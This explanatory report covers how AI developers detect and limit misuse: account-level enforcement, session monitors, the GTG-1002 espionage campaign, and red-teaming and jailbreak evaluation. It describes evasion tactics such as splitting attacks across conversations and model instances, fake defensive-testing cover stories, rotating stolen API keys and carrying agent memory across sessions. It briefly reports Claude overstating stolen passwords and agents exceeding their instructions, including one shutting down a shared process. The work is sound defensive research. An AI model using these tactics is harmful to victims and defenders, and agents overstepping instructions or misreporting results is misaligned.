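Nikolaou and colleagues' software checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. The software traces the possible paths through the plan, and if any path skips the approval, it rejects the plan and reports the problem's location to the planner. It simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it can also reject some safe plans.

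All of these versions assume, as CaMeL does, that the user's request is trustworthy. If the payroll thief is the user, the planning model treats his request as a trusted instruction, and CaMeL protects the resulting plan from interference by anyone else.

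## Detecting repeated misuse across conversations and accounts

Most limits on an agent do little to stop a malicious user such as the payroll thief. But when he uses a hosted model, the developer's servers can record what he asked for, which tools the agent called and what the safeguards blocked. Account-level enforcement relies on these records.

### Patterns that single messages don't contain

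If the thief spreads his job over ten conversations, he might ask in one how the payroll software stores its files, ask in another for a script that tests logins, and ask in a third how to copy a very large folder. An administrator could make any of these requests, but together they look suspicious, especially if the server belongs to a company the user doesn't work for.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives other examples of misuse that may show up only across several interactions, such as repeated probing of the safeguards or coordination between accounts. Honest users also rephrase blocked requests, so one retry is weak evidence of misuse, but twenty retries in an hour, each with a new cover story, are much harder to explain as honest use.

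Requests can also escalate, for example from general questions about a type of flaw to requests for a working exploit against a named target. OpenAI may act against dual-use work when it sees this pattern or other signs of malicious intent.

A large operation can also hide behind separate identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes about 70 news sites that looked independent. Investigators traced them to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency, partly because the sites used the same hosting. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and a request to rewrite any one of them could have passed for ordinary editing.

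### From a signal to a ban

The developer first collects signals, including refusals, the agent's tool calls and blocks by real-time monitors. A long agent session can produce more signals than a language model can judge at once, so the developer then condenses the session.

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has built a misuse detector and tried it on its own staff's agents. It splits long sessions into overlapping chunks and keeps a reference to each original event, so reviewers can trace a finding back to the evidence. Snowflake says a cheap model screens the activity and a stronger one examines whatever looks dangerous, using additional context. Software then combines the findings into one result per session. If a model returns an empty or garbled answer, the system records a failure instead of treating the session as harmless.

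The developer then needs to decide which accounts to look at first. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic uses to rank attackers. Up to 35 points depend on the person's apparent intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 depend on how much the model and the product could contribute to the harm, and the last 30 on the actual or potential consequences.

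In a scored set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, the number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). Using Claude to move between machines inside a compromised network was a better marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

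The score partly reflects consequences that investigators had already established, so it is better evidence about how to rank known attackers than about how to spot new ones. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

OpenAI may send accounts that pass certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals with potential violence, explains that automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant, so human reviewers consider the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time.

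OpenAI lists several possible responses for GPT-5.6. The last column gives the likely cost of a mistake.

| Response | What changes | If the user is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | OpenAI examines the account more closely | Less privacy |
| Stricter blocking | The system blocks more of the account's requests | More interrupted work |
| Invitation to trusted access | The user can apply to have their identity and purpose checked | An application and a wait |
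| Restricted access | The account loses advanced biology or cyber capabilities | No advanced work in that field |
| Suspension or ban | The account stops working | Loss of unrelated work too |

OpenAI chooses among these based on the product and circumstances, so an account doesn't have to go through every one. The invitation is useful because a professional tester and a thief can produce the same pattern of blocked requests, and the tester may be able to prove who they are.

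Astra refuses more cyber requests from accounts rated higher risk, so an account can lose access to dangerous help well before OpenAI has enough evidence to ban it.

### One bad user among thousands

Many people use a model through another company's product. If OpenAI could act only against that company, it might have to cut off all 50,000 of the company's customers to stop one thief.

Companies can attach a safety identifier to each request. This stable code represents the end user, and the company can scramble it to hide the user's name or email address. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that when suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the individual user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. Customers can appeal if they need access back before the seven-day restriction ends.

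Identifiers are optional, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, but the threat to the whole organisation gives companies a strong reason to use them. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks an identifier completely and currently has no way to unblock it, so a mistake could shut out an honest user indefinitely.

A dishonest user may sign up again with a new email address and get a new identifier. OpenAI leaves it to the company to prevent this. Identifiers may also pass through an intermediary. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes them to several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

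### How suspension changes the odds

It matters whether anyone tracks how often an attacker is blocked. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, and each step gets past the safeguards 90% of the time. If the first block ended the attack for good, the attack would succeed with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%.

An attacker who can retry blocked steps without penalty will eventually finish. If the safeguards block 10% of attempts, a 100-step attack takes about 111 requests on average (100/0.9), 11 more than it would without them.

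Now suppose the developer suspends the account at the fifth block. The attacker has to complete all 100 steps with no more than four blocks along the way:

P = 0.9^100 × (1 + 10 + 50.5 + 171.7 + 442.1) ≈ 0.018

The terms in brackets cover zero to four blocks. The term for one block, for example, is 10 because the block can happen at any of 100 steps, with a 10% chance at each. Altogether, the attacker succeeds about 2% of the time.

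| Rule | Each step passes 90% of the time | Each step passes 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First block ends the attack | 0.003% succeed | 90% succeed |
| Suspension at the fifth block | 1.8% succeed | Over 99.99% succeed |
| Free retries | All succeed, after about 111 attempts | All succeed, after about 100 attempts |

The last column shows what a universal jailbreak might achieve. Nine in ten attackers would finish without being blocked, so a rule that counts blocks would rarely affect them. The developer would have to notice the attack in a later review of the whole session.

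These calculations assume that every step has the same chance of passing and that the outcomes are independent. In practice, an attacker may do better than calculated because he learns from each block how to word the next request, or worse because some steps fail however often he tries them.

These figures also apply only if the attacker has one account. If he can open new accounts and continue where he left off, he would need about three to get through the expected 11 blocks. If he had to start over each time, he would need about 56. Someone attacking an outside server can usually continue, because a password he stole yesterday still works after OpenAI suspends him. Suspension is therefore much more effective if new accounts are hard to get or the developer can link them to the old ones.

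A simple count of blocks would also catch honest users. If a programmer's agent makes 200 exchanges a day and a monitor wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, the programmer can expect three false blocks over 30 days. If the errors are independent, a rule that suspends accounts after five blocks in 30 days would suspend about 18% of such programmers every month. A developer therefore has good reason to consider how serious the blocked requests were and whether they form a pattern.

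### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group designated GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

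The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive tests. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude didn't have the wider context that would have revealed the attack.

Claude mapped the targets' networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as the move from scanning to exploitation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

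Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, but doesn't say how long the campaign had been running by then. The company spent the next ten days working out the operation's full extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Some of the group's accounts presumably kept working for part of that time.

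Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100. The group had used 30 attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of accounts rated medium risk, but its software let Claude link those techniques into a continuous operation. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have missed how dangerous the group was.

Outside experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* noted that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which investigators usually publish. These technical traces let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some critics called the story "made up" and others thought the company had exaggerated it.

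The main dispute was over how much Claude had done by itself. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarised the sceptics' case. In their experience, agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

The complaint about evidence was fair, because Anthropic says it analysed the speed, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't explain how it got from these to a figure of 80% to 90%. The sceptics' view of what agents can do is harder to defend now that even an open-weight model meets most objectives in simulated attacks on corporate networks. That makes Anthropic's account more plausible, though it can't confirm what an older model did in 2025.

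### Stolen keys and smaller groups

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several cases it includes the attackers' network addresses and domains, which responds to part of the earlier criticism. In July 2026, Microsoft also described a method of spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group.

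Anthropic found that methods like those of GTG-1002 had spread to much smaller groups. One Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates. Its agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue the work without repeating the story behind it. This makes any one session less informative for a monitor.

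A lone French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. He ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. He rotated the keys so that his requests would blend in with the owners' own.

Stolen keys undermine account-level enforcement because they let one attacker spread activity over several accounts, each of which may have a long and harmless history. Banning these accounts would also punish the victims. The developer has to cancel each stolen key and tell its owner, but the attacker can then switch to another key.

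The record of caught operations also gives little indication of how many the developer misses. Anthropic chose the most notable cases. It first identified one of them, a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, through a tip from outside investigators. Much of that account's work looked like the writing of an ordinary local journalist.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit copying. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but so might the models' shorter time in use, restricted access to some of them, or misuse that nobody has found.

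### How often a flag is right

Snowflake has published an unusually detailed check of its session monitor. Reviewers examined 610 internal sessions that the monitor had flagged. They looked at the original requests, the agents' actions and any evidence that someone had authorised the work.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible, not confirmed | 2 | 0.3% |
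| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved case were real. Most false alarms came from work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. If Snowflake had automatically suspended the user after each flag, it would have interrupted about 27 authorised sessions for every confirmed case.

Snowflake warns against treating these results as the monitor's accuracy in normal use, because the monitor selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The confirmed cases included agents that exceeded their instructions as well as misuse by people. The monitor might have higher precision on a public service simply because such a service attracts more attackers than a company has among its employees.

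In a further trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security. The first screening found potentially risky activity by every tester, but the system issued no alerts once it took into account the work they were authorised to do.

The other trial covered about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineers, and the detector flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a shared workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like network scanning.

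Snowflake now screens about 18,000 agent sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36, which is few enough for people to review. At the same rate, a service with a million sessions a day could have up to 2,000 flags, so it would need a much more selective automated review before involving staff.

Snowflake can also look up an employee's role and the limits of an authorised test, whereas a developer like OpenAI usually has only the customer's word. OpenAI accepts that account-level enforcement is a "coarse tool" for dual-use work and will flag some valuable defensive activity. It presents trusted access as a better route for people doing that defensive work. Giving a mistaken block a thumbs-down helps improve the system, but OpenAI says it doesn't immediately lift checks on the account.

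### Privacy and customers whose data is not retained

A developer can compare a conversation with earlier ones only if someone has kept a record of them. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and answers. An attacker could wait more than a month between the steps of a job, though OpenAI can keep logs for longer when it needs them to prevent harm.

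Some businesses handle medical records or trade secrets and can't let OpenAI keep their data for even 30 days. Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Monitors can still block a harmful request as it happens, but they have no earlier requests to compare it with.

Anthropic at first refused the exception for its strongest models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), business customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later announced a programme that would let them keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

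OpenAI's approach, Private Safety Processing, uses automated systems to look for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. OpenAI receives an alert with a category and severity, and the customer can investigate and decide whether to share more.

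This arrangement suits an honest company with one dishonest employee, because the company can read the evidence and knows what the employee should be doing. Snowflake helped design the system and plans to feed the alerts into its own detector. But if the customer is the attacker, it controls the evidence and has no reason to share it. OpenAI then has to decide whether to ban the customer based on the alert alone.

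OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It has to notify the customer in writing before doing this, which would warn a malicious customer. Once zero retention is withdrawn, OpenAI staff may read the content that its classifiers flag.

### Resellers, other providers and the problem of speed

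Fraudulent resellers sell cheap access to models through accounts that belong to someone else. The developer sees requests from many strangers coming from one account, and the reseller has little reason to send accurate safety identifiers. Anthropic reports that these networks keep adding stolen keys as the old ones run out. When the developer closes an account, the reseller can move its customers to another.

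Attackers can also divide their work between companies. The payroll thief might get his login script from one provider and his exploit from another, so each would see only half of the pattern. Anthropic shares findings with other companies and governments, but it can only observe the use of its own models. If the thief runs some steps on an open-weight model at home, no developer will have a record of them.

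Even a correct ban may come too late. In one case that Anthropic attributes to suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, an attacker who started with a single stolen login token took full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. OpenAI's original procedure for GPT-5 was to warn an organisation whose requests repeatedly looked dangerous, then usually wait seven days before cutting off its access. Only an automatic block or suspension can prevent the damage from an attack that fast, though a later ban still protects future victims.

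Slower enforcement should work better against the novice in OpenAI's biology threat model, who would probably need help for weeks rather than hours.

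## Pressure-testing the stack before release

Banning an attacker doesn't help a company whose files they have already copied, so developers red-team the stack before release. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. OpenAI has used outside testers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

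A single working jailbreak is useful because it proves that a gap exists and gives the developer something to fix. Testers also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful tasks in which an attack succeeds. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often can't support the comparisons people base on them, partly because of problems that arise before any attack is run.

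### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Suppose a tester plays the payroll thief and gets the model to explain how a port scanner finds the open entry points on a network. Reviewers might disagree about whether this is a successful attack or an ordinary networking lesson. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends settling such questions before testing, by turning each rule in the developer's usage policy into a requirement for the safeguards. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.

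Test requests have to break the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They judged that answering the set's ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven and would be fine in two. The study that introduced the set had reported an attack success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure is a poor measure of safety if the policy allowed many of the answers.

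*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme from Scale, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. Graders first score the user's request before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent request look malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only has to direct it at a target.

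The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If the model writes a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check his own code and critical when he named a target. Graders judge the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a tool count as providing the tool. They also test each topic in four versions of increasing risk, and a model that refuses a legitimate version fails too.

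Other testers use other scales, which makes findings hard to compare between companies. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

### Choosing what testers can see

When an ordinary attacker fails, he usually can't tell which safeguard stopped him. Testers with grey-box access can see some of the system's internals. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a connection that behaved like the product but also showed the classifiers' labels in real time. They could also read the chain of thought in which the reasoning monitor worked through its decision.

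This access helps testers find more weaknesses in the time available. They can also check whether a stack works only because attackers don't know how it is built, in which case a leak could undo it. But the results overstate how quickly an outsider would succeed. Testers presumably also keep their accounts after repeated violations, while an outsider risks a ban.

The four organisations began testing on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month, using both human experts and automated methods. They focused on universal jailbreaks. If an attack produced prohibited output on several different examples, OpenAI then tried it on longer agent tasks, where it most wants to block misuse. OpenAI says it mitigated every finding before launch, but doesn't say how many there were or name the organisations.

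### Attacking one layer, then the whole stack

Developers can test a single layer to find where a repair is needed, but they have to test the whole stack to learn what an attacker would get. OpenAI ran both kinds of test with the best jailbreak from its automated search on GPT-5.6.

The search for universal jailbreaks used several kinds of program and took more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. This unit converts time on other chips into time on an A100, an Nvidia AI chip. A thousand A100s running nonstop would take about 29 days. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per GPU hour, the search would cost about $1 million, which a state or a large criminal group could afford. An outsider would also have to send the attempts through accounts that OpenAI monitors.

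OpenAI then ran the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent solved the task, which meant getting past all the safeguards over hundreds of tool calls.

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the first version of the stack | 10.0% |
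| With the jailbreak, after fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show how much capability the model keeps under attack. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards can also make the model less capable. If one got every request through but left the model able to solve only 5% of the tasks, counting refusals would suggest that the stack had failed completely, even though the attacker had gained very little. This jailbreak lowered the model's score by only 0.6 percentage points, so an attacker who got past the blocking would have had almost all of the model's ability.

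Trained refusal did almost nothing against this jailbreak. Adding blocking safeguards cut the attack success rate from 83.0% to 10.0%, preventing about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

That result depends on the length of the tasks. If each task takes 200 tool calls and the safeguards stop runs at random, catching about 1% of calls would be enough to cut the success rate from 83% to 10%. At the same catch rate, about 90% of attacks needing only ten calls would get past the safeguards. Real blocks probably cluster on certain tasks, so the true figures will differ, but a stack that does well on long tasks may still be weak on short ones.

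### Grading the results

CyberGym measures whether the agent completed a task. Written answers need a judge, which is often another language model, and its mistakes change the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship, where *a* is the true success rate:

measured rate = recall × a + false-alarm rate × (1 − a)

Recall is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In the paper's example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because its mix of missed successes and false alarms differs between the models, it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

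A judge's false alarms matter most when a stack is strong and few attacks succeed, just as a monitor's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags when harmful conversations are rare. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would give a measured success rate of 5.9%.

Judges may also count a false answer as a success because it looks convincing. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models deliberately gave false information while appearing to help. Five grading methods classed 57% to 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which checks each step against web sources and then checks the order of the steps, still accepted 42%.

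Wu and colleagues also used this method to recheck answers that earlier benchmarks had labelled successes. On three of the four benchmarks, they reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers as invalid. Many published success rates may therefore overstate how much usable help attackers got. But a model that gives a wrong answer may still have failed to refuse, and its next attempt may be correct. The researchers intend their check to supplement refusal tests, not replace them.

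The number of attempts can affect a jailbreak's measured success rate more than the judge does. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new jailbreak counted as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the older one was judged on a single answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The comparison therefore couldn't show that the new jailbreak was better.

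An attack success rate is easier to interpret when it comes with the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimated how often at least one of 15 prompt injections would succeed in a given scenario. OpenAI reports a rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Scale's comparison of six models

In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues tested six models on 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as exploitation and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

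The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 810 of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 44% and 1%, but they could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs code, and then having cyber experts judge whether what it builds is dangerous. The figures for the six models, however, come from prompts that each got a single written answer. They measure how often a model gave prohibited help, but not how often an attacker could have used that help to complete an attack.

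Part of the gap may also come from monitors, which a downloaded model lacks. Scale has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need such tests.

### Fixing the stack and reading a zero

Once testers have found a working attack, the developer changes the stack and runs the same attack again. It also has to check that the fix hasn't increased over-refusal. In OpenAI's campaign on GPT-5.6, the fixes cut the best jailbreak's success rate from 10.0% to 0%.

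Zero successes in a test don't mean that the true success rate is zero. If an attack works with probability *p*, it fails *n* independent times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%. An attack with that rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time.

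The last column of the table shows what the upper bound would mean for an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts.

| Attempts in the test, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

Even if 1,000 attacks all fail in testing, an attacker who gets 1,000 attempts could still be almost certain to succeed. This is another reason to combine blocking with account-level enforcement, which makes it harder to make that many attempts.

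OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts its 0% is based on, so nobody outside the company can work out the bound. The attempts probably weren't independent either, because they all used the same jailbreak and OpenAI had just changed the stack with that jailbreak in mind. Whatever blocked it on one task probably blocked it on the others.

Testing this jailbreak on more tasks would give firmer evidence about how the stack handles it, but not about how well the stack resists new attacks. To estimate that, OpenAI would have to repeat the search against the repaired stack and count how often it found another universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute was still finding universal jailbreaks in its last round of testing before launch.

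### Old attacks and new ones

After fixing a gap, the developer should add the attack that exploited it to its regression tests, the set of past attacks that it reruns on every new version. The gap can reopen when the developer retrains the model or replaces a monitor. This is especially likely with activation classifiers, because each new model needs its own set.

OpenAI reran known jailbreaks from earlier rounds against Astra and its safeguards together, and found no significant setbacks. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed. The jailbreaks that did get Astra to help with exploits came from OpenAI's searches for new techniques.

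A regression test uses a fixed set of attacks, so it is easy to repeat and lets developers compare versions fairly. But developers also use these attacks to decide what to fix, so the score can improve without the stack becoming much harder to beat. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that defences which pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt.

Adaptive tests let the attacker read each answer and change approach. OpenAI runs one on the model alone, using automated attackers that work over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This test measured Astra's improvement against adaptive attackers, using attackers that differ considerably from those OpenAI used in training.

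Allowing more attempts makes the test harsher, but it also makes grading errors more likely to affect the result. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of being marked harmful at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI expected scores to vary more at high numbers of attempts for this reason, and described the GPT-5.6 results as directional rather than definitive.

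### Who does the testing

OpenAI reports the computing hours for its automated searches but not what it pays outside testers, so the costs below are only a general guide.

| Tester | Main cost | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Salaries | Detailed knowledge of the stack, but possibly the same blind spots as its designers | Low |
| Hired firms | Fees | Expert work on targets agreed with the developer | Moderate, because the developer pays |
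| Government institutes | Public money and the developer's staff time | Mostly severe risks | High, though the developer controls access before release |
| Public bounties | Prizes and staff time to check reports | Many people with different approaches, but uneven effort | Fairly high, though the developer sets the rules |
| Automated attackers | Computing | Very large numbers of attempts, limited by the search method | Low when the developer runs them |

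The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence. Bounties can bring in far more people than a firm could assign. Anthropic's contest, for example, had 405 invited participants. Some developers also run bounties after release.

Human testers can't keep up with the number of models and possible attacks. OpenAI built GPT-Red, an automated attacker, because existing red-teaming methods didn't scale and its newest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers.

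Computing hours are a poor measure of how thorough an automated search was. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU hours for one part of its Astra campaign, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6. But the Astra figure excludes the computing that the attacker models used, and OpenAI says its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing.

Firms that repeatedly test a developer's models learn its policies and safeguards, so they don't start from scratch each time. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with a regular client. OpenAI values these long relationships for the expertise they build, but outsiders can't judge the effect on the firms' independence without seeing the firms' own reports.

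Four private organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock prohibited behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. OpenAI found jailbreaks in its own searches but doesn't say whether they met these criteria.

Access may explain part of the difference. Many of OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, while the private organisations received feedback on which stage of the stack had blocked them. The private organisations' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many hours they spent looking.

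## How long the protections hold against determined attackers

The time an attack takes matters because the developer has time to notice and ban an attacker who needs a month to break the stack, but not one who needs ten minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute often reports how long its attacks take. Its testers work with developers and pose as attackers, trying to build universal jailbreaks.

### A fortyfold difference in biology

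The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The testers found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The jailbroken models answered prohibited questions nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Some of the jailbreaks took far more work than others. The institute compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The attacks had success rates of 98% on the first model and 89% on the second.

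Seven hours is about 40 times as long as ten minutes, but the two times reflect different kinds of work. In ten minutes, a tester can look up a known attack and apply it. Once a developer has blocked the known attacks, the tester has to invent one, so the time can jump from minutes to hours even if the safeguards are only somewhat better. A jump that large is hard to repeat. If the time grew fortyfold every six months, the next model would take about 280 hours to break and the one after it more than 11,000.

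The institute credits the progress to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitors and training models to reason over the safety policy, and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. It also expects a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack.

Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute's other comparisons show that the result depends strongly on what the testers attack.

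| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request, same model | Non-biological misuse: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
| Type of access | Open-weight model: 20 minutes | Well-defended closed model: 5 hours |
| Developer, biological misuse only | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |

Changing the type of request on a single model made a thirtyfold difference, nearly as large as the difference between the two models released six months apart. One reason is that developers build some monitors for only one kind of misuse, so they don't cover other requests. Another is that blocking dangerous help in biology inconveniences fewer legitimate users.

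Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute, describes in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* how a model can look very robust in its system card, and then people quickly post examples of its toxic output online. The developer focused on defending against a small set of requests, and the public tried different ones. Protection can be uneven even within a defended category. The institute's testers found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

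### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity

The institute's next test with a published time was in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent sessions.

The apparent big improvement, from ten minutes for non-biological requests in 2025 to six hours, rests on a loose comparison because the institute doesn't say what kind of non-biological request took ten minutes or whose model it was.

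OpenAI then updated the stack several times. The version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't check whether the final changes worked. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from its other outside testers, but that result doesn't cover the institute's jailbreak.

The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI changed the system. Its testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let an agent finish long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. On public benchmarks of offensive security work, the model appeared to keep its abilities under these jailbreaks.

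With a single jailbreak lasting through a long task, the number of turns gave little protection.

Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute still expected that further testing would reveal similar ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra had activation classifiers, which GPT-5.5 lacked, yet testers did not clearly take longer to get past their protections. This is disappointing, but the classifiers may still have helped. "Often within hours" is too vague to compare with six hours, and the testers had already practised on GPT-5.5. The classifiers may also have stopped many weaker attacks, which an account of successful attacks would not include.

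### Later tests and newer models

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks.

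FAR.AI published this result in late July 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI had reported that the institute broke GPT-5.6 in every round. Both results can be right, because the institute's experts had detailed inside knowledge of the safeguards and OpenAI had made further fixes by launch. "Held" also means only that FAR.AI's attacks failed, and a different team might have succeeded.

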